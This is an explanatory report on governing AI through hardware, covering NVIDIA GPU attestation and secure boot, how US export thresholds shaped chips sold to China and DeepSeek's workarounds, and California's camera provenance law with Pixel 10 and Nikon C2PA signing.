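# Building AI governance rules into chips, firmware and software

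## The layers of an AI chip where a rule can be applied

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). Governments have written rules about which countries may buy these chips, which customers a cloud company must identify, and how much computation a developer may use on a model before extra duties apply. Officials can enforce some of these rules with paperwork alone, but others depend on the hardware because a person outside a data centre cannot tell which chips are inside or what they are computing. "Hardware-enabled mechanism" is policy writers' term for a function built on a chip's hardware or firmware to help enforce such rules.

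A rule might forbid the use of a chip in a particular country. The United States has had roughly this kind of rule for China since October 2022, and enforces it largely by having exporters check buyers against a blacklist of organisations. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts how this can fail. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. After the inspectors left, there was nothing about the chips to alert anyone that they had been moved.

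### From the fuses to the cluster

A working chip sits at the bottom of a stack of hardware and software in which each layer relies on those beneath it. The lowest layer consists of transistors and a bank of fuses, tiny links that the manufacturer burns once to store a number permanently. The country rule first needs this layer to provide a way to tell the chip from every other. On the H100, a GPU from NVIDIA's "Hopper" generation, the fuses hold a unique secret key. The silicon has no locating device, however, and NVIDIA states that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

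The root of trust is the small part of the chip on which every other security check depends. It consists of the fused key and a little start-up code in permanent memory. Under the country rule, it would sign the chip's replies to location checks. In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. The signature shows that the reply came from this chip and not from a stand-in in a country the rule allows.

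Firmware is the low-level software on the chip's own control processors. It could implement the rule with code that responds to the server's signal, or with code that checks for a valid licence and slows the chip down if there is none. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed sending an early version of such a licence to exported chips as a firmware update.

The driver runs on the server's ordinary processor and passes commands and data to the GPU. It would carry the location server's signal to the GPU and the signed reply back. Programming libraries, such as NVIDIA's CUDA, sit above the driver, and AI frameworks, such as PyTorch, use those libraries. Both are of little use for enforcing a rule about where a chip is located. They would matter more for a rule about what the chip is used for, because this is the level at which a series of multiplications can be recognised as training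 a model.

Cluster software, the top layer, assigns jobs to thousands of chips and monitors their health. It can also record which building each machine is in. NVIDIA offers an optional service at this layer called Fleet Intelligence, whose small monitoring program reads data from each server but, according to NVIDIA, changes nothing there. The trade site Wccftech reports that NVIDIA's opt-in software can also indicate which country a chip is operating in.

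| Layer | Who controls it | Can it change after sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors and fuses | Chip designer and its manufacturer | No |
| Root of trust | Chip designer | No |
| Firmware | Designer writes and signs it; owner installs it | Yes, with the designer's signature |
| Driver | Designer supplies it; the server's administrator runs it | Yes |
| Libraries and frameworks | Designer and open-source projects; users choose the version | Yes |
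| Cluster software | Data-centre operator | Yes |

In this table, the layers that a regulator could still reach on chips already sold are mostly layers that the owner can also alter. For example, an operator who has opted in to monitoring software can opt out before shipping the chips elsewhere. Firmware is a partial exception because the owner can decline an update but cannot write one, which probably explains why so many proposals rely on it. Some firmware updates are also one-way. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers who use the company's security modes with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later that NVIDIA does not support returning to version 1.7.1 or earlier.

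Software can also activate unused hardware in chips that have already been sold. The H100 reached the market in late 2022, but the software for its main protective mode arrived only in July 2023, according to *NVIDIA Hopper H100*, a page from the security-software vendor Edgeless Systems. Owners could gain this security function months after buying the chip only because NVIDIA had already built in the necessary circuits.

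### How an H100 shows what it is running

NVIDIA has only partly documented its start-up and reporting sequence. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University pieced much of it together in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They added tracing code to the open-source parts of the driver, intercepted messages between the software and the chip, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

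At the factory, NVIDIA burns a private key, the Device Identity Key, into the chip's fuses. It also issues a certificate for the matching public key, identifying the holder of the private key as a genuine NVIDIA GPU. Nobody can change the private key afterwards, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it.

When the server powers up, secure boot starts, a sequence in which each piece of code runs only if its digital signature is valid. A small controller called the Foundation Security Processor goes first. Its permanent start-up code checks the signature on the controller's firmware, and on boards with a separate security chip, that chip checks it too. Next the driver hands over the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. This firmware usually comes bundled with the driver and passes through ordinary, unprotected memory, so anyone who runs the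 server could tamper with it on the way. However, the chip will not start edited firmware, because the Foundation Security Processor verifies NVIDIA's signature on the opening portion before that portion can run, and the opening portion then verifies the remainder.

To prove anything to an outsider, the chip needs attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the code it is running. The chip computes hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of its firmware components and settings. It also mixes its fused secret with some of these hashes to produce a second key, the attestation key, so altered firmware would yield a different key. The Device Identity Key signs the attestation key's certificate.

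A program called a verifier checks the GPU's attestation report. For the H100, it typically runs on the customer's side. The verifier first collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate instead of the one that came with the driver, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It then checks with an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. If these checks pass, it requests the report. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one measured component, along with the driver and firmware versions, and is signed with the attestation key. Finally, the verifier downloads NVIDIA's list of expected values for those versions and compares them with the values in the report. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches,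 the customer can switch the GPU to "ready" and start work.

For the country rule, a pass would show that the chip is a genuine H100 running unmodified firmware, but not where it is, who owns it or what it computed last week. A government would also have to rely on NVIDIA, which supplies the certificates, the revocation service, the firmware and the expected values. The IBM and Ohio State team could not determine which processor on the chip produces the report, because an NVIDIA talk points to one and the company's patents point to another. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, as both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip, though a foreign regulator might still be concerned.

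Some chips of interest to export officials also have this capability. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list the firmware needed for the same protective mode on the H800 and H20, which NVIDIA made for Chinese buyers under US export limits.

### What changed after the H100

NVIDIA has since released two generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The first Vera Rubin racks shipped to paying customers in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. The main change is that the protection covers more equipment. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) acknowledges that when a customer groups eight Hopper GPUs, the traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts those links. With a compatible server processor, it can also exchange encrypted data directly with the customer's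 protected memory, whereas Hopper has to copy everything through a shared staging area.

Vera Rubin extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and their CPUs. NVIDIA says that customers can check the CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload against reference values. The workload check would interest a regulator most, but this is the manufacturer's own account, and the reference values again come from NVIDIA. In a conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) said that attesting dozens of components as one system is a challenge and that attackers can try to relay or substitute parts.

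Attestation is also changing from a check customers run before a sensitive job into routine maintenance. Fleet Intelligence repeats the check daily or on demand, but only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the Hopper chips already in data centres are monitored without the signed proof.

### Protected areas and counters

A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. For the H100, it spans two processors: the customer's program starts in a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD server CPU, and the GPU reserves a protected region of its own memory. Data passing between them is encrypted. A hardware firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers from the operator. Gu and colleagues tested that firewall by reading the entire register space, which took about 4.2 million reads. With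 protection on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 fields still gave real values, and the team wants NVIDIA to explain what they are for. The team also found that some command traffic carries unencrypted labels, which an operator could use to follow the progress of commands without seeing their contents. Such an environment could be useful for governance because a developer could prove a fact about a training run, such as the amount of computation, without handing over the data or the model.

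The performance counters already on the chip are the obvious source for that amount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the H100 can count floating-point operations (the basic unit of AI arithmetic), instructions, memory accesses, power use and the traffic on its links. These counters were built for debugging, and software can reach them through firmware interfaces, so they make a weak meter if the owner wants to cheat. NVIDIA also turns them off in the full protective mode, because someone could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing. A separate developer mode makes them available again. Metering a fully protected training run with these counters would therefore require NVIDIA to change how the full protective mode works.

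That conflict arises because NVIDIA built the features for customers who rent GPUs in someone else's data centre and do not want the operator to read their medical records or copy their models. The idea grew out of an older feature that stops people from copying decrypted films out of graphics memory. Similar mechanisms keep unauthorised apps off iPhones and cheats out of online games, and Google uses one to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Governance proposals would use these features against a different adversary. Under the country rule, that adversary is the chip's owner, who keeps it in a locked building and has unlimited time to tamper with it. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what its protection covers, and CNAS, though it favours reusing the features, accepts that they need hardening first.

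### What a rule may ask for

Ansari sorts hardware mechanisms by function. Monitoring detects what people use computing power for, verification proves that a claim of compliance is true, and enforcement constrains or penalises use that breaks the rule. The country rule could require any of these. A regulator that wanted only monitoring might accept the operator's inventory, which cluster software can supply today. Verification would require a signed and timed reply from the chip, which depends on the root of trust and the firmware. For enforcement, the chip would have to stop or slow down in country X even if the owner cut all outside connections, for instance through an offline licence that expires unless renewed.

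Each step relies more on the layers that are hardest to change. NVIDIA's chips already support a good deal of monitoring and verification of their identity and firmware. The enforcement that exists mostly serves the manufacturers' own interests. Secure boot allows only NVIDIA's firmware to run, and CNAS notes that some firms offer licences that let them switch off certain chip features remotely. No comparable function yet restricts which countries a GPU can be used in.

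People who accept this description of the hardware hold four different positions on what to do with it. Some want to add checks to chips already in use, beginning with software and firmware that can confirm which country a chip is in. Others would build enforcement into new chips, with a hardened security module that blocks any chip lacking up-to-date firmware or a required licence. A third group opposes any mandated controls in chips, arguing that attackers could exploit a switch built for a government and that such a switch would give customers a reason to buy elsewhere. A fourth group would verify compliance from outside the chip, using evidence such as power consumption, cloud companies' records and physical inspection.

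## How export limits have already changed chips and their software

US export limits on AI chips are the best-documented case of rules and AI hardware changing each other. The limits are numbers that an official can compare with a chip's datasheet, and they don't involve keys, firmware or attestation. They cover how fast a chip calculates, how fast it exchanges data with other chips and, more recently, how fast it reads its memory. Since October 2022, NVIDIA has twice made chips for China that fell just under these limits, and US officials have twice changed the rules to cover them. Chinese engineers rewrote their software to get more out of the chips they could buy.

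### October 2022: a limit with two conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes US export rules, set the original limit in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions, and if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, was at least 4,800. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work on short and long numbers on one scale, so 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both come to 4,800.

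NVIDIA's A100, the company's main data-centre GPU before the H100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992. Its links run at 600 GB/s. The chip was therefore 4% over the performance threshold and exactly at the bandwidth threshold, so officials presumably had it in mind when they set both.

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so NVIDIA only had to change its chips enough to avoid one of them. It kept their arithmetic speed and slowed the links between chips. The A800 was an A100 with 400 GB/s links, and the H800 was an H100 with links cut from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s.

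The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the 600 GB/s rate, so cutting the rate with a firmware or driver setting that a customer could reverse would not have been enough. NVIDIA said at the time that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

### October 2023: total processing performance and density

A year later, the bureau had learned that chips the limit did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. Its revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), relied on arithmetic performance alone. The rule dropped the link-speed condition, as the National Law Review noted, and replaced it with two new measures.

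Total processing performance, or TPP, is a tidier version of the 2022 score:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which datasheets conventionally count as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the manufacturer's advertised speed. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its highest score counts. Companies had complained that the 2022 formula could be calculated in more than one way. For example, it used the largest bit length of any input or output, so a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers and writes 32-bit results might have scored double. The 2023 formula uses only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication.

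Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic circuits with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced chips, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding silicon with older, flat transistors to the package.

The bureau added density to stop customers from buying many smaller chips instead. If a company divided an 800 mm² chip with a TPP of 16,000 into ten 80 mm² chips, each would have a TPP of 1,600, far below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 20. All ten would need a licence, because the rule requires one for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

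According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said that the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800. That threshold was apparently not needed to capture them, because both chips exceeded the rule's TPP limit of 4,800 once link speed no longer mattered. The A800 has a TPP of 4,992 and the H800 about 15,800.

### How closely the H20 fitted

NVIDIA's next chip for China was the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 296 trillion at 8 bits, and either figure gives a TPP of 2,368. It uses the same 814 mm² piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the arithmetic hardware disabled, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.91.

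The 2023 rule has four tests for data-centre chips, and meeting any one of them brings a chip under control:

| Test | Result for the H20 |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Not met: TPP is 2,368 |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more | Not met: density is 2.91 |
| TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800, and density from 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Not met: TPP is 32 too low |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Not met: density is 0.29 too low |

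The H20 fell 1.3% short of the third test's threshold. Another two trillion 16-bit operations per second would have raised its TPP to exactly 2,400. It fell about 9% short of the fourth test's threshold, and only because the chip was so large. With the same TPP, any chip smaller than 740 mm² would have met that test. NVIDIA was using a nearly full-size chip to deliver 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance.

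The last two tests define a tier with milder restrictions. Exporters could send data-centre chips in that tier to China without a licence if they notified the bureau and it did not object within 25 days. The H20 needed neither a licence nor this notification.

The table below, worked out from NVIDIA's published specifications, shows how the designs followed the measure.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
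|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

When the rule limited link speed, NVIDIA sold fast processors with slow links. When the rule later limited arithmetic speed, NVIDIA restored the links to full speed, cut the arithmetic speed and fitted faster memory than the H100 had. The resulting chip, the H20, was poor for training large models but rather good for running them. A model that is writing text has to reread its parameters from memory for every word or so, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed.

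### 2025: a licence requirement without a published number

In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. According to NVIDIA's notice to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. The government was again restricting chips by link speed, a criterion it had dropped in 2023, and had added memory speed. It instructed NVIDIA directly and did not publish a new threshold that designers could aim just below.

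NVIDIA warned of up to $5.5 billion in charges for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. By July the US government had promised to grant licences after all, and in August NVIDIA agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from licensed sales. By then Chinese regulators were questioning the company about alleged security risks in the H20, and sales did not recover.

### 2026: the H200 and the testing laboratory

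On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X, in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the terms in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). These chips still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

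This time officials set the limits to fit the chips. The H200 is well within both. By AMD's figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit, and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s.

The January rule also changed who checks a chip's specifications. Under the earlier rules, a chip's score came from the highest speed the manufacturer advertised. Now an independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory, which must have its headquarters in the country and no financial stake in the sale, chooses the sample. It confirms the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and link bandwidth, and the amount of memory in its package. The exporter must also explain any change in the chip model's specifications since launch.

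Another condition discourages the kind of redesign that produced the H20. For each product, the total TPP that a company sends to China may not exceed 50% of the total TPP it has shipped to customers in the United States. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so the company could not send any to China.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. The chips therefore have to travel through an American laboratory, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they enter the country. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) doubt that officials can do much checking after that. The laboratory can establish what a chip is capable of, but not who will use it later. Once the chips are in China, a buyer can redirect them or hide the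 real user behind a shell company.

Few of the chips reached mainland China. A Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February that NVIDIA had not sold any there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, gave no reason for the halt.

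### From limits on chips to limits on data centres

A Chinese company does not have to import a chip if it can rent one in, say, Malaysia. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses this by adding up the TPP of the chips in a data centre. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries.

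Customers can try to stay below a limit on the total, just as designers stayed below the limits for a single chip. Tang and Tran had reported this concern in February: if a customer could split a job across ten clusters, regulators might need a threshold ten times lower to notice it. The November rule partly addresses this by counting linked data centres together. A customer who rents smaller amounts from unconnected operators would be harder to catch.

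Some members of Congress want stricter limits on the newest chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would ban exports of Blackwell-class chips to China and let Congress block licences for less powerful ones. (A separate bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on exported chips.) NVIDIA's B200, a leading Blackwell chip, has a TPP of roughly 36,000 and memory bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s. It is far above the January limits, so applications to export it to China already face a presumption of denial. The ban would matter mainly because it would take the decision away from the Commerce Department, which changed its treatment of H200 exports with a single rule and no public comment period.

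### How DeepSeek worked around slow links

The H800s that Chinese companies bought before the 2023 rule remained in their data centres. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how the company's engineers adapted to the hardware.

Their main difficulty was communication between GPUs. V3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Each of its main layers contains 256 small sub-networks, or experts, and each fragment of text goes to only eight of them. The experts sit on different GPUs, so the GPUs constantly have to pass data to one another. Inside a server, they use NVIDIA's NVLink connections, which the company had slowed on the H800. The engineers got about 160 GB/s in each direction from these links, and about 40 GB/s from each network card connecting one server to the next.

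With the experts spread over eight servers, a fragment of text could have had to go to all eight. DeepSeek restricted each fragment to experts on at most four. The fragment's data crosses the slow network once for each server, and faster links inside the server then pass it to the right GPUs, so the restriction halves the worst-case traffic between servers. It also limits which experts the model can combine, which means a US rule about link speed influenced the design of a Chinese language model as well as its code.

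The engineers also trained without tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each large multiplication across several GPUs, which then have to exchange results at every layer. They wrote a schedule called DualPipe that interleaves two streams of work so that the GPUs can calculate for one while moving data for the other. For much of the work, they used 8-bit numbers, which take up half the space of 16-bit ones.

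The workaround used up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing units, about 15%, to move data instead of doing arithmetic. DeepSeek's engineers recommended that manufacturers build dedicated circuits for this job, so an adaptation to one export rule has become advice for future chips. Not all of DeepSeek's design choices were responses to the limits, though. A company with full-speed H100s would also want to save memory and network traffic, and mixture-of-experts models are older than the H800.

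NVIDIA may have contributed too. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that NVIDIA had given DeepSeek technical support. His letter cited NVIDIA records that attributed the results on the H800 to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Moolenaar also linked DeepSeek to the Chinese military. NVIDIA replied that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, and that it would make no sense for that military to depend on American technology, but this did not address the claim about technical support. Supporting a customer who had bought the H800 legally was ordinary business, but it also helped the customer recover some of the performance the export rule had removed.

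### What the limits still cost

DeepSeek's V3 is evidence mostly about the 2022 export limit, which left the H800 with all of the H100's AI arithmetic, although critics often cite DeepSeek as proof that the export limits in general failed. Software can partly hide slow links by moving data while the processors are busy, but it has no similar way to hide missing arithmetic, and the H20 lacks 85% of the H100's. Better algorithms reduce the arithmetic a model needs, but American companies with unrestricted chips can use them too, especially when DeepSeek publishes them.

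People on both sides of the trade have said that the limits hurt Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Tang and Tran expect the H200 to ease Chinese companies' shortage of computing power in the short term. They say the H20, previously the best chip these companies could legally buy, has about one-sixth of the H200's power. They also cite an estimate that the January terms would allow China to buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

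It is harder to say how much the limits have slowed Chinese AI, because Chinese companies have not relied only on permitted chips. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Grace Blackwell hardware, possibly in data centres outside China. If so, those models are weak evidence of what a company could achieve with H20s and good software.

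The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are also ambiguous evidence that China no longer needs NVIDIA. Reuters reports that Chinese companies face growing demand for computing power and that several large ones had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware. Beijing has reportedly tied some import approvals to purchases of Chinese chips, and Tang and Tran give the ratio as 70 to 30. They warn that each new American condition increases the incentive to use domestic chips, whose designers have no reason to care about a TPP threshold.

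## Cameras and phones that sign images: a provenance duty in hardware

The US export limits changed how fast AI chips are, but none required a chip to prove anything to an outsider. A California law about AI-generated images comes closer to doing so. From 2028, it will require makers of cameras, phones and sound recorders to build devices that record the provenance (origin and later history) of what they capture. The best-protected devices of this kind rely on secure keys and attestation, as the H100 does. Several companies already sell such devices, and one company's system has failed publicly, so there is some evidence of what such a rule needs besides a chip.

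### How an AI rule reached camera makers

California first imposed a provenance duty on AI companies through its AI Transparency Act, which lawmakers passed in 2024 and which took effect on 2 August 2026. The Act requires companies that offer image, video and audio generators to hide a machine-readable disclosure in the output. A forger can avoid this by using a generator that adds no disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also notes in *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) that screenshot tools and file compression can strip out watermarks, and that someone can make a real photograph look fake by passing it through an AI system that adds a watermark and changes nothing else.

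The state therefore decided to label real images too. The committee describes a plan to label AI content "fake", label a significant portion of real content "real", and have online platforms display the labels.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), or AB 853, put the second step into law when the governor signed it on 13 October 2025. It covers any "capture device" that can record photographs, audio or video. Its examples are cameras, phones and voice recorders, but the wording seems broad enough to include laptops and video doorbells. Manufacturers must let users include a hidden disclosure giving the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date when the device created or altered the content. Devices must embed disclosures by default, so users who don't want them will presumably have to turn them off.

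The duty applies to devices that a manufacturer first produces for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028. That appears to mean new models, in which case a company could keep selling a 2027 camera unchanged. The penalty is $5,000 per violation and each day counts separately, so a single violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million.

None of the facts on that list requires a security chip. Cameras have written much the same information into ordinary metadata for decades, and anyone with free software can change it. California requires AI companies to make their disclosures extraordinarily difficult to remove but set no such standard for cameras. Device makers must comply only as far as technically feasible and consistent with "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body. The obvious candidate is the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity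 (C2PA), an industry group, which uses digital signatures. But the bill doesn't name C2PA, and a manufacturer could perhaps argue that ordinary metadata is enough.

California amended the act twice on 30 September 2026. SB 1000 extended it to AI systems with fewer than a million users and dropped a requirement to offer visible labels, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). AB 2713 revised the duties of online platforms. Neither appears to have changed the duty on device makers, which has been enacted but does not yet apply.

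The European Union's AI Act has no equivalent duty for cameras. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, and other parts of the article require organisations that use such systems to disclose deepfakes. The law firm Bristows reports that the marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code that the European Commission published in June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). A phone maker might still come under Article 50(2) as an AI provider if its phones include a generative editing tool.

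### How a Pixel 10 signs a photograph

Google's Pixel 10 phones, announced in August 2025, attach a signed C2PA record to every JPEG photo taken with the built-in camera app. Lynch and Hanna (2025) describe the design in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*.

Before anyone takes a picture, a security chip called the Titan M2 generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside. The phone then asks Google's certification authority, a service that vouches for keys, to certify the public key. With the request it sends an attestation, which lets Google check that the phone is genuine and started up securely in an approved version of Android, and see how recently its owner installed security updates. The attestation also identifies the app that asked for the key and confirms that the key was created inside the chip. If the checks pass, Google issues the certificate.

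When the user presses the shutter, the image sensor sends its readings to the main processor, a Tensor G5, and the camera software turns them into a JPEG. The software hashes the image and puts the hash in a record with a description of how the phone made the picture. The Titan M2 signs the record with its private key. The software then attaches the record to the file, along with the certificate and a signed timestamp.

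The phone needs the time-stamp because certificates expire. A photo from 2025 should still pass a check in 2035, and the time-stamp shows that the phone signed it while the certificate was valid. Cameras usually get time-stamps from a server, which requires a connection. The Pixel therefore keeps a second clock in a protected part of the Tensor, where the user can't change it. The phone sets this clock whenever it is online, and the clock keeps running offline for as long as the phone stays on. If the phone restarts offline, it presumably can't produce trusted time-stamps again until it reconnects.

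To check the photo, a viewer's software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. If anyone has changed a pixel, the two won't match. The software then verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate and follows the chain of certificates up to an authority it trusts. It should also check whether the issuer has revoked any of those certificates.

Google had put the Titan M2 in earlier Pixels, so much of the new work was in other parts of the system:

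| Part | Contribution to a signed photo |
|---|---|
| Tensor G5 | Anchors the attestation at start-up; runs the protected clock |
| Titan M2 | Creates and stores the signing keys |
| Firmware and Android | Start securely; report the system's state and latest security updates |
| Camera app | Computes the hash; writes the record and attaches it |
| Google's servers | Check the attestation; issue certificates |

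The phone signs the finished JPEG, so everything between the sensor and the signature has to be trustworthy. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the security of any claim depends on the app and the operating system, and on users keeping both up to date. The camera app has C2PA's highest current security rating, Assurance Level 2, and Google is helping C2PA define higher levels with protection deeper in the hardware. At launch the Pixel's camera signed only photos, but AB 853 also covers video and sound.

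### What the signature proves

A valid signature on an unedited Pixel photo is good evidence that Google's camera app on a genuine Pixel 10 produced the file at about the stated time, and that nobody has altered it since. If someone edits the photo in Google Photos, with or without AI, the program adds an entry to the photo's provenance record. An editing program that doesn't support C2PA, the record's format, might drop the record or leave it with a hash that no longer matches the image. Anyone can also delete the record deliberately, since C2PA makes provenance information tamper-evident but doesn't prevent its removal, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

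The signature doesn't prove that the scene was real. If someone photographs an AI-generated picture on a good screen, the photo will pass every check, because the camera did record the light that reached it. A photo of an event staged by actors will also pass. A real photograph can also have a false caption. AB 853 requires a date, which would help expose an old picture of a riot passed off as new, but it doesn't require a location, so the record might not show that the riot was in another city.

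A missing record doesn't show that a picture is fake either, since most cameras don't sign anything. Lynch and Hanna cite research on the "implied truth effect", in which people who see labels only on AI images wrongly assume that everything else is real. Google therefore sorts images into those with verifiable proof of how they were made and those without. This avoids the word "fake", but users could easily make the opposite mistake and distrust every unsigned photo. Senator Becker, who wrote SB 1000, warned the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that visible labels suggest unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either is true.

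### The privacy objection

A device that signs every picture could also identify the person who took it. If a phone used one key for all its photos, anyone could compare the signatures and see that the photos came from the same phone. Someone who posted holiday pictures under their own name and pictures of police violence anonymously would then reveal their identity. Requesting certificates is also a risk, because the certification authority might keep a list of who received which certificate.

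Google uses each key and certificate for only one image, so two photos from the same phone have no key in common. It also uses attestation instead of user accounts, which lets its servers verify that a request comes from a genuine phone and app without learning who owns the phone. Google says it doesn't log IP addresses or similar information that could tie a certificate to a user.

The one-image rule protects users more, because it limits what even a hostile stranger could learn from the signatures. Users have to take Google's word that it keeps no logs. Neither measure removes identifying details from other metadata, such as the location that many phones save with a photo.

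Nikon, by contrast, requires photographers to register with its cloud service before they can sign images. This may suit a news agency that wants credit for its pictures, but it would worry an anonymous source. AB 853 requires the device's name and version but not its serial number or the owner's name. It doesn't require single-use keys or forbid user accounts.

### What happened to Nikon's certificates

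Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera through a firmware update on 27 August 2025. Eight days later the company confirmed a fault in the feature, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Photographer Adam Horshack had shown that a user could make the camera put a valid signature on an image it should not have signed. Nikon suspended the service and, as Digital Camera World reported in *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, said it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

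Even after the certificates were revoked, cameras that already had one and had not since connected to Nikon's cloud kept signing images, as heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains. Websites that check C2PA images also kept accepting them, because the standard procedure at the time didn't include checking whether a camera's certificate had been revoked. Nikon didn't control those websites. It could write new firmware, which heise thought would probably be necessary, but owners would still have to install it.

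The H100's verifier, by contrast, checks for revoked certificates with NVIDIA before it requests a report from the chip. This is easier to arrange when one company supplies both the chip and the service, and the customer running the check wants it to be strict. A photograph may pass through dozens of apps and websites, and any one that skips the revocation check can mislead its users.

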